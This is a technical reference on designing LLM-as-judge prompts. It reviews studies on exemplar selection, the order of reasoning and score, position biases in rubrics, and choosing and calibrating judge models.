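If scored examples help, human-labelled ones are better, since examples that the judge has scored itself can only repeat its own standard. Cases near a boundary are likely to be more useful than obvious ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) provides some support for this from a related task, in which GPT-4o-mini had to copy out the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles. On articles that two other models had failed on, the best of three ordinary example sets gave a precision of 0.25, meaning that about a quarter of the copied text was relevant. Examples in which only a small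 part of the article was relevant raised this to 0.34, while a balanced sample gave 0.23. These examples had no scores, so the result may not carry over to verdicts.

Evidence conflicts on whether examples should match the topic of the item being judged. Saha and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which a small Llama model did better with many examples from the same search query as the document being judged. In the interview study, however, using the three past answers most similar to the new one gave a kappa of only 0.292, against 0.363 for the fixed mixed set. Most past answers had fairly high scores that were close together, so the three selected rarely included a weak answer. Whatever topics the examples cover, each topic should appear with more than one verdict. If both rejected examples concern medicines, the judge may learn to reject answers about medicines.

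For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the safest starting point is an equal number of accepted and rejected examples. Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers tend to choose good answers as illustrations, so an unchecked set will often contain too many accepted ones. Their study does not show what to do when acceptable answers are rare, because humans accepted 57% and 64% of the answers in it, which is close to an even split. If only one answer in ten deserves acceptance, an even split might make the judge too lenient, and only a comparison with human labels can show whether it does. For a judge that gives scores, one low, one medium and one high example is a reasonable first set, with the order varied so that the last score is not always the same.

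Because a single draw can mislead, Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the average and spread over at least four draws, along with a run that has no exemplars. For a judge that accepts or rejects, this could work as follows:

1. Set aside 20 human-labelled items, ten accepted and ten rejected, from several topics. Keep them out of the test set.
2. Divide them into five sets of four, each with two acceptances and two rejections.
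3. Run the judge on the same test items with each set, and once with none.
4. For each run, record the acceptance rate, the false accepts and the false rejects.

Suppose the five sets of exemplars give acceptance rates of 58%, 60%, 61%, 62% and 64%, an average of 61%. Two prompts with different exemplars could then differ by several points just because of which exemplars were drawn. To test a change of wording, a developer should therefore use the same exemplars in both prompts.

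Another option is to omit exemplars and correct the judge's scores afterwards with a formula fitted to human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that this correction was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, while showing the judge rated items as examples still improved its results. If only a few rated items are available, they are probably better used as exemplars.

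Once the judge is in use, a developer can show it the same set of scored examples for every item or choose one of several sets at random each time. With a fixed set, all items are judged under the same conditions, but any bias in the set affects every label. Random choice makes individual verdicts less repeatable, but the biases of different sets can partly cancel out. They will not cancel if every set contains mostly accepted examples, so each set needs to be balanced first.

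## Ordering the rubric, the reasoning and the score

The order of all the parts of a judge prompt can matter, not only the order of the exemplars. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it.

The example prompt at the start of this reference has the judge give a reason and then a score. Once the judge has written that an answer "omits treating the stain before the wash", it is unlikely to give a 5. If the order is reversed, the judge has to pick the score first, so its reasons can't change the score. After writing a 4, it will probably explain why the omission is minor.

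Many current models also reason privately before their visible reply. A score on the first line may then still follow a long chain of reasoning, so the order of the score and the reasoning in the visible reply should matter less.

### Reasons first or score first

An early test came from Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*. They had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues that contained faults such as repetition and contradiction. The scale ran from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems, so a higher score is a harsher one. These are the average scores for three of the models:

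| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Asking gpt-4-0613 for reasons after the score made almost no difference to its scores, while asking for them before the score added about two points. The order hardly affected the newer gpt-4-1106-preview, but its average rose by nearly a point when the prompt asked for reasons after the score. Reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it, but the request for them could have, because it told the judge to "point out the issues". With a blander request, the same model's average fell from 8.18 to 7.55.

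Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so their study does not show whether the harsher scores were more accurate. The gaps between formats shrank when the researchers removed a set of special scoring rules from the prompt.

More recent work gives some support to putting the verdict first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decide whether medical and scientific answers met individual criteria. The judges gave a verdict alone, a verdict followed by a critique, or a critique followed by a verdict. A majority vote of three larger models supplied the correct labels.

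Putting the verdict before the critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. Compared with critique first, the judges accepted more of the good results but also more of the failures. In both this study and most of the 2024 results, the judge was more lenient when the verdict came first, so changing the order can bias the labels in one direction.

Two other results in the study favour verdict-first output but need careful reading:

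- The critique matched the verdict more often when it came second, in seven of eight settings. That is what one would expect of a critique written to justify a decision already made, and it does not show that the decision was sound.
- Verdicts changed least between strict, neutral and permissive instructions when they came before the critique, again in seven of eight settings. The team counts this as robustness, but a judge should respond when its instructions about evidence change.

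Verdicts without any critique were the most repeatable. The team suggests that a weaker judge may write a faulty critique and then follow it.

One comparison with human labels points the same way. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that an OLMo2-32B judge, scoring short texts from 0 to 2, agreed more with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. Putting the score first also let the researchers omit the explanation, which cut the output from about 150 tokens per verdict to 10. The result comes from one older open model on one simple task, so it justifies testing both orders but is not enough to prefer one.

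### How reasoning narrows the spread of scores

A single score omits the probabilities the judge gave to the other scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6, and another answer a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. The most probable score is 7 for both. A developer with access to the probabilities can use them to compute a weighted average of the scores, which gives 6.6 and 6.9 and separates the two answers.

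Written reasoning can remove much of this information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked judges for a score from 1 to 9, either directly or after a brief explanation. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores was about 0.8 points without the explanation and 0.3 with it. The explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, which then largely determines the score.

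The effect on accuracy depended on the form of judging. These are percentages of RewardBench pairs judged correctly, using averaged probabilities and counting a tie as half right:

| Judge | Form | Explanation first | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scores each answer | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | Picks the better answer | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scores each answer | 72.7 | 79.3 |
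| Llama 3.1 8B | Picks the better answer | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Scores each answer | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Picks the better answer | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Scores each answer | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Picks the better answer | 69.7 | 48.8 |

All four judges scored single answers better without the explanation, but the three small ones needed it to choose between two answers. Wang and colleagues think a direct comparison demands more of a small model, so the gain from reasoning outweighs the lost detail.

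Part of the harm comes from how the team read the scores. They let each judge write one explanation, then averaged over the scores that could follow it. Sampling several explanations might have restored some of the spread in scores, since the explanations could have disagreed. When the team used only the most probable score, GPT-4o did slightly better with the explanation (85.1%) than without it (84.0%).

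The narrowing also matters to anyone who treats a judge's probabilities as a measure of confidence. After writing an explanation, a judge may give one score a probability close to 100% even though a different explanation would have led to another score.

### Taking the reasoning away

The judges in that study date from 2024, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. Current models that have had such training lose a lot when a developer turns it off. In a November 2026 test, Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had GPT-5.6 and the small Qwen3.5-4B return only a verdict and a probability, with private reasoning on or off. The figures are percentages correct:

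| Test | GPT-5.6, off | GPT-5.6, on | Qwen3.5-4B, off | Qwen3.5-4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 84.4 | 93.1 | 65.6 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar | 87.8 | 89.6 | 67.3 | 84.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 72.3 | 85.0 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 most on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct. The gain was larger still when GPT-5.6 scored sixteen answers to a question with a single right answer. Its top-scored answer was correct 74.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% with it.

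Much of this benefit may come from solving the problem rather than from deliberating about quality. Subramanian also tested 14 models that return probabilities without writing any text. Eleven of them reached 90% to 93% on JudgeBench when given a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, which scored about the same when it reasoned. On RewardBench 2, which covers more than factual correctness, the reference answer made several of the strongest models less accurate.

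In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether pairwise judges kept the same preference when the two answers swapped places. More reasoning made the judges only slightly more consistent, while having the judge generate its own rubric reduced inconsistencies by 16%.

For a judge that checks correctness, the evidence favours reasoning before the verdict. For scores of style or general quality, the evidence is mixed, and Subramanian did not test the reasoning versions on human preferences between open-ended answers. If people need an explanation but the developer does not want it to affect the score, the prompt can ask for it after the score. Readers should treat that explanation as a justification, not as a record of how the judge decided.

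### The order of the score levels

A single reversal of the score levels, as in the Ant Group test, cannot separate a preference for a place in the list from a preference for a particular score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the two by rotating the list. For a five-point scale they used ten orders:

```
1 2 3 4 5     5 4 3 2 1
2 3 4 5 1     4 3 2 1 5
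3 4 5 1 2     3 2 1 5 4
4 5 1 2 3     2 1 5 4 3
5 1 2 3 4     1 5 4 3 2
```

Each score appears twice in each position across the rubric orderings. If an answer deserves a 4, an unbiased judge will therefore choose each position twice. Over many answers, it should choose each position 20% of the time, however common each score is.

The team tested six open models on four datasets at temperature zero. This table shows how often each judge chose the first and last places on the two datasets with human ratings, HANNA (short stories) and SummEval (news summaries):

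| Judge | Stories, first | Stories, last | Summaries, first | Summaries, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first level listed and Gemma-3-27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Both preferences also appeared on the other two datasets. Since every judge received the same prompts, the direction of the preference must come from the model.

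If the levels are listed from 1 to 5, a judge that prefers the last place favors a score of 5. Listing them from 5 to 1 would then tend to lower Gemma-3-27B's scores and raise GPT-OSS-20B's. This is an inference from how often each judge chose each place, but it means that the same layout could inflate one judge's scores and deflate another's.

The bias appeared even though the prompt asked for written feedback before the score. Changing the temperature made no difference, and more private reasoning did not reliably help. For GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, the bias statistic fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

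For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine, so a prompt that describes only "pass" and "fail" can also bias the verdict.

Xu and colleagues also tried several changes to the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and writing the levels as a paragraph instead of a list increased the bias by about 20%. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over several orders also reduces it.

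### The order of the criteria

When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also matters. Xu and colleagues had the same judges score all six story criteria or all four summary criteria in one reply, without explanations, and rotated the criteria in the same way. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on one of the summary criteria. Some gap between the highest and lowest of several averages would appear by chance, but chance would not produce 58 significant results out of 60.

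A likely cause is that the judge writes the scores one after another, so each can depend on those before it. For example, a 5 for fluency may make a 2 for coherence on the next line less likely.

Adding a criterion to a joint prompt may therefore shift the scores for the existing ones. Suppose a rubric lists usefulness and then clarity, and a developer adds accuracy at the top. The wording of usefulness and clarity has not changed, but both have moved down a place and now follow a score for accuracy, so their averages may shift. The developer should recheck the old criteria after adding a new one. Adding it at the end disturbs them less.

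### One call or several

Scoring each criterion in its own call prevents one score from influencing the next. The usual argument for doing so is the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion affects the scores on the others. Both human raters and LLM judges show this effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that it was, on average, about as strong in 12 LLM essay judges as in the more affected human raters.

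Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two methods directly in September 2026. Three inexpensive current models each gave 5,003 verdicts on essays, dialogues and other answers with human labels, first with one criterion per call and eight days later with the whole rubric in one call. The team then repeated the whole-rubric calls on about a tenth of the items to measure noise. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the whole rubric did better:

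| Judge | Flip rate on an identical prompt | Excess flip rate | Accuracy change | Accuracy change without learner essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 9.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.4% | 3.5 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.1% | 10.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

For two of the judges, switching method changed about one verdict in ten more than noise alone would, but accuracy barely changed. These excess figures are approximate because the team repeated only the whole-rubric prompt on these items and because the models may have changed over the eight days.

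Some individual changes were also larger than the averages. On essays by learners of English, Luna was 5.9 points more accurate with the whole rubric. Its scores were too low under both methods, but they rose by about a quarter of a level with the whole rubric. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. On answers to everyday questions, Luna was 5.3 points less accurate with the whole rubric.

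Weaker judges may have more trouble with a joint prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that judging all criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The small Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient at every position in the list of criteria, especially the early and middle ones, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Because the correct labels in that study came from other models, the comparison with human labels deserves more weight for current judges.

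Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more, but not in proportion to the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests this way, but paid only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Separate calls let a developer add or reword one criterion without changing the prompt for any other. For a rubric that changes often, that may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

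### The rubric before or after the text

There is very little evidence on where to put the rubric. No published test seems to compare placing it before and after the judged text while keeping everything else the same. Researchers use both layouts. Zhang and colleagues put the criterion after the text, Rao and Callison-Burch put it before, and Xu and colleagues put it after the text for single scores and before it for joint ones.

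Placing the rubric before the text to be judged and placing it after are both plausible choices. Most language models process a prompt in order, so a judge can apply the criteria as it reads the text if the rubric comes first. Putting the rubric last keeps the criteria close to where the judge writes the score. These arguments don't establish which layout gives more accurate verdicts.

The effect of order on cost is easier to predict. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if it matches the opening of a recent request. Developers can therefore save money by starting with the long text that many calls repeat, whether that is a rubric used for thousands of answers or one answer judged in many separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch placed each criterion before the text, so they paid for the full text again in nearly all of their separate calls to Luna.

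A team might therefore move the rubric just to save money, without thinking of it as a change to the judge. Nobody knows how much the move affects verdicts, so it needs the same before-and-after comparison as a change of wording.

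## Choosing the judge model

A developer whose judge gives different verdicts after harmless changes to the prompt's wording may hope to fix this by paying for a better model, which could be larger, newer, or trained to reason before answering. The most capable current models tend to be all three, so comparing a cheap judge with an expensive one rarely shows which property made the difference.

Replacing the judge also changes verdicts. When Weng and colleagues gave four judges the same agent records, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts, so swapping one judge for another would have changed at least 12% of them. By comparison, the largest excess flip rate for an equivalent rewrite was 10.4%.

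### Larger judges

In the Ant Group study, listing the score levels in reverse changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores, 29% of Qwen3-32B's and 24% of GPT-4o's, which suggests that larger judges are steadier. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the same two Qwen3 models, along with the 14-billion-parameter version between them, and found no steady gain from size. The table gives the loss of agreement from rewording, with repeat agreement in brackets:

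| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.060 (0.912) | 0.042 (0.930) | 0.044 (0.996) |
| Relevance | 0.032 (0.908) | 0.004 (0.960) | 0.036 (0.992) |
| Preference | 0.065 (0.827) | 0.050 (0.912) | 0.027 (0.996) |
| Coherence | 0.168 (0.728) | 0.204 (0.780) | 0.272 (0.976) |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Ant Group team counted every changed score, including those that would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. The larger Qwen3 models also did better by that count in JudgeSense, where agreement between wordings rose with model size on all four tasks. On coherence, for example, agreement rose from 0.560 to 0.576 to 0.704.

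Much of that gain came from lower noise. Qwen3-8B changed 27% of its coherence scores even when the prompt stayed the same, so there was less agreement for a rewording to reduce. Three of the twelve results have repeat agreement below 0.90, which is too low for a fair comparison of sensitivity to wording. On factuality, the margins of error overlap widely, so a modest benefit from model size remains possible.

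Another pair of models in the benchmark provides more evidence that size helps. Llama 3.3 70B lost less agreement than Llama 3.1 8B on every task, including coherence (0.220 vs. 0.332) and factuality (0.048 vs. 0.114). Both models had repeat agreement above 0.92 throughout, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. But the larger model is also a later version, so the gain may not come from size alone.

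Larger judge models are not consistently less sensitive to other changes to the prompt. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly judges favour particular positions in a list of five score levels, where 0 means no preference. The preference was weaker in GPT-OSS-120B (0.019) than in GPT-OSS-20B (0.080), but stronger in Gemma-3-27B (0.114) than in Gemma-3-12B (0.069). It was nearly equal in the two Qwen3.5 models.

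Total parameter count can also be a poor guide to a judge's consistency. In their 2025 study of pairwise judges, Feng and colleagues measured how often a preference did not hold when the two answers were swapped. On closely matched answers, the rate was 38.8% for Qwen3-4B, 41.3% for Qwen3-30B and 33.1% for Qwen3-235B. The rate was lower for models that use more parameters per token. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion, fewer than Qwen3-4B, while Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion. These rates include noise because the team ran the judges at their default temperatures.

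### A much more capable judge

The best evidence that a capable judge can ignore wording comes from GPT-5.6-sol. Its excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites of the safety policy was −0.8 points, so its verdicts changed slightly less often than when the identical prompt was rerun. None of the three kinds of rewrite had an effect above noise. The judge still followed the policy, since switching from the strict version to the lenient one flipped 59% of its verdicts, all from unsafe to safe.

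Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate it "Fragile", because 31% of its flips fell on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. They combine three results into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of threshold flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips on clear cases under equivalent rewrites)

For GPT-5.6-sol the first two terms are zero, because the formula counts a negative excess as zero. The third term is 0.3 × 0.31, which brings the score down to 0.54. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, although its excess flip rate was higher.

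The 31% figure is a weak reason to rank GPT-5.6-sol lower, because it is a share of all flips, including those caused by noise. GPT-5.6-sol is sometimes inconsistent on clear cases, but the rewording may not be the cause.

A stronger reason for caution is that the team tested GPT-5.6-sol on only one policy. GPT-5.4-mini also looked steady on that policy but did worst of the four small judges on the second, so GPT-5.6-sol might not stay steady under a different rubric.

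Including noise, equivalent rewrites changed about 5.5% of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts and 4.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Claude Haiku's verdicts were slightly more repeatable overall, even though wording affected them more. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same prompt would reduce GPT-5.6-sol's noise, but it would not remove the effect of that prompt's wording on Claude Haiku's verdicts.

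### Newer versions

A new version of a model can be much less sensitive to rewording than the one it replaces. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the loss from rewording in JudgeSense fell from 0.298 to 0.062 on coherence and from 0.100 to 0.016 on factuality. The newer model was noisier on coherence, which could have hidden some of its sensitivity. But agreement between the two wordings also rose, from 0.688 to 0.840, so most of the improvement is probably real.

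Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, lost more on coherence than the older Llama 3.3 70B (0.330 versus 0.220). It was also the least stable of the 16 judges with readable results on all four tasks.

Upgrading the judge does not always improve accuracy either. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four human-labelled datasets. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, and also produced a clear gain on Chatbot Arena votes. No later step in size produced a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests, and Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-1.7B on two of the datasets.

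Accuracy on answer pairs never differed by more than 2.2 points between consecutive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7, and no difference was statistically significant. The tests compared only consecutive releases, so several small gains could have added up without any one of them being significant.

On LLMBar, the more accurate judges were also more consistent. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. Adding harmless padding to an answer changed 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. In a limited check with other prompts, stronger judges were again more consistent. These results support choosing a more capable judge over a very weak one, but they are weaker evidence about how to choose between two good ones.

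The newest judges in JudgeSense and the safety study date from about mid-2026, and JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models. More recent judges, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, appear in studies from October 2026. One of these, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), compares versions of a rubric by how well they separate correct outputs from flawed ones, which does not show whether an equivalent rewrite would change the verdicts. There is still little evidence about how the latest models respond to equivalent rewrites, so a developer who uses one will need to test it.

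### Judges trained to reason

Reasoning improves many judges' accuracy, as the tests of GPT-5.6 with reasoning on and off showed. Whether it makes them less dependent on rubric wording is a separate question. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. They made six kinds of change that should not affect a verdict and measured how often Qwen3-4B's preference stayed the same:

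| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| State that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Say who wrote an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Mention the writer's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about the writer | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Make the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

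The average rose from about 85% to 91%. None of these changes rewords a criterion, so the result shows that a thinking judge is less affected by distractions, but it may not carry over to rubric wording. The thinking mode also ran at a slightly lower temperature (0.6 against 0.7), so without repeated runs of the same prompt, some of the improvement could be due to lower noise.

On safety questions, a rubric helped more than thinking did. Qwen3-4B was 84.2% accurate with a plain prompt, 87.7% with thinking, and 95.3% with a rubric but no thinking. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalized refusing harmless requests. A model cannot work out a developer's policy by reasoning if the prompt leaves it out. Some models are also too small to benefit from thinking. On the same questions, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy only from 47.8% to 48.1%.

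Two comparisons between related models point in different directions:

- DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason, was steadier than DeepSeek-V3 when Feng and colleagues swapped the order of closely matched answers. Its preference failed to hold in 39.6% of pairs, against 46.7% for V3.
- In JudgeSense, Magistral Small, Mistral's small reasoning model, lost about as much agreement on coherence as the ordinary Mistral Small (0.124 against 0.126), and slightly more on factuality.

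The Mistral comparison concerns rewording itself, but the benchmark was run with reasoning suppressed wherever a model's supplier allowed it. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about a judge that is free to reason.

### More reasoning effort

Some models have a setting for how much they reason. Raising it made GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts somewhat more consistent when the order of the answers changed, but did not reliably reduce GPT-OSS-20B's bias towards score levels in certain positions in the list.

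*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found no effect of effort level on Claude Opus 5's choices in 18 dilemmas, each run 40 times per level. Higher effort made the model reason more often, but the margins of error for its choices overlapped at every level. The model chose between courses of action and did not judge answers against a rubric, so the result is only loosely relevant here.

None of these experiments varied reasoning effort and rubric wording together, so a developer who raises reasoning effort to improve accuracy should test whether verdicts also become more stable when the rubric is reworded.

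### Why stability figures differ so much

A judge can be steady under one kind of change and sensitive to another. GPT-OSS-120B showed very little preference for any position in the list of score levels, but its scores still depended on the order of the criteria. In the safety study, different rewrites also affected different judges. Weng and colleagues looked at the records on which at least one judge in a pair changed its verdict. Both judges had changed on less than 20% of those records for every pair, and on less than 5% for two pairs. A test set built from one judge's failures could therefore miss most of another judge's failures.

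A judge's stability also depends on how difficult the items are. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences when the answers came from six models of varied ability, and 25.0% when all six came from a single model. Judges in AI feedback training often compare several answers from the model being trained, and a benchmark of easy pairs would greatly overstate their stability in that setting.

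### A stable judge can be wrong

Stability across prompt wordings is a poor basis on its own for choosing a judge model. On the coherence task in JudgeSense, a program that always answered 4 without reading the summary would be perfectly stable, and it would match the human score on 34.8% of items. The most accurate of the 25 judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human score on 45.2%, and only six judges reached 40%.

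Low sensitivity to equivalent rewrites is therefore good evidence only if the judge also responds when the rubric's meaning changes. The small Qwen model tested by Bagaria and colleagues often did not respond to such changes.

Stability and accuracy often go together. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest average loss from rewording among the judges with readable results on every task, and it was the most accurate on factuality, at 96.0%. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, accuracy on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.957 with the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. But those judges ranged from very weak to strong, which makes a high correlation more likely, and the relationship may be much weaker among judges of similar ability.

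### What moves when the judge is replaced

Changing the judge model usually shifts the overall level of the scores first. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of complicated instructions, had three judges assess the same saved answers from 14 models. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 gave passing verdicts on 68.1% of tasks, GPT-OSS-120B on 64.3% and GPT-5.5 on 61.2%. The gap of about 7 points between the most and least lenient judges was nearly four times the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the tested models.

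The shift varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.0% of its own tasks, while the other two judges passed 73.3% and 74.2%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were closer, at 76.0%, 71.7% and 71.0%. Claude's larger gap could mean that it favours its own writing, though one case isn't enough to establish this.

Two judges whose scores differ by a nearly constant amount can still disagree on a close comparison. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 both gave higher scores than the usual judge, GPT-5.6, but their rankings of the models correlated with its ranking at 0.92 to 0.94. GPT-5.6 scored Claude Opus 5 above GPT-6 Astra, 0.565 to 0.530, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored GPT-6 Astra slightly higher, 0.595 to 0.591.

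An unchanged ranking can also hide a different conclusion. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) measured how well AI agents completed 50 tasks with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions for the task. The developers then had a second judge score the same work:

| Agent | Judge | Without skill | With skill | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 82.2% | 3.8 |
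| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.9% | 78.0% | 10.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 79.0% | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 73.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.5 | 71.5% | 74.4% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.7% | 66.2% | 5.5 |

Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, which the developers take as a sign that their rubrics are robust. But the skill appeared to help Claude Opus 4.8 more than twice as much under the second judge. The agent that benefited most was GLM-5.2 by GPT-5.5's scores and Claude Opus 4.8 by Claude Sonnet 5.5's. With only 50 tasks, some of this difference may be noise.

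### What to measure before replacing a judge

A single accuracy figure can hide a change in how readily a judge accepts answers. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* instead reports two rates, the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. Here is an invented example with 100 acceptable and 100 flawed answers:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers passed | 90 | 80 |
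| Flawed answers caught | 80 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 55% | 45% |

The new judge is just as accurate, but it accepts 20 fewer answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error costs more.

Before switching, a developer can compare the two judges as follows:

1. Have both judges assess the same saved answers with the current prompt, and run each judge twice. This gives each one's repeat agreement. Any rewriting of the prompt to suit the new judge should come later, as a separate change.
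2. Compare the verdicts with human labels, counting false accepts and false rejects separately.
3. Break the changes down by the system that wrote the answers. Include some answers from the new judge's own model family, in case it favours them.
4. Test both judges on two or three equivalent rewrites of the actual rubric, and on one version that is deliberately stricter. A good judge should have a low excess flip rate on the rewrites and reject more answers under the stricter version.
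5. Count refusals and unreadable outputs. Yang and colleagues also recommend recording what the program does with a verdict it cannot read, because a default such as "choose the first answer" can look like a change of opinion.
6. Record the exact model version, the date, the temperature and the reasoning setting.

The test items should resemble the judge's real work, including close calls if it will have to choose between similar answers. If the new judge is more accurate but noisier, the budget should allow for several runs per item. If it ranks answers well but scores them all lower than the old judge did, any pass mark based on the old scores needs resetting.

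## Making verdicts less dependent on one wording

Developers are unlikely to find a single wording that every judge model interprets the same way. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) sorted reworded judge prompts by six features, such as whether the prompt gave the judge a role and how it specified the output. None of the features consistently increased agreement between judge models. Developers can instead choose a procedure whose results depend less on any one wording, ranging from a formula applied to existing scores to a panel of several models.

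### Adjusting scores afterwards

The cheapest option is to fit a formula that converts the judge's scores to the human scale, then apply it to later scores. This requires a set of items that people have scored, but no extra calls to the judge. One version matches the distribution of the judge's scores to the distribution of human scores. If people give a 5 to the best 10% of answers, the formula turns the judge's highest 10% of scores into 5s, whatever numbers the judge used.

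Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, using GPT-4o mini on argumentative essays, summaries, essays by learners of English, and short texts generated from data. With 200 human-scored items, adjustment raised the weighted kappa of a plain scoring prompt by 0.04 to 0.11 on all four tasks, and the gains were about the same with 100 items. But for a method that scores each trait separately, adjustment lowered weighted kappa on the argumentative essays from 0.557 to 0.496.

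Adjustment removes a judge's general leniency or severity. It can't correct a judge that ranks a weak answer above a strong one, because raising or lowering the whole scale leaves the order unchanged. The developer also has to refit the adjustment formula after each change in wording. If a new wording raises the judge's scores by half a point, the old formula will pass most of that rise on to the adjusted scores.

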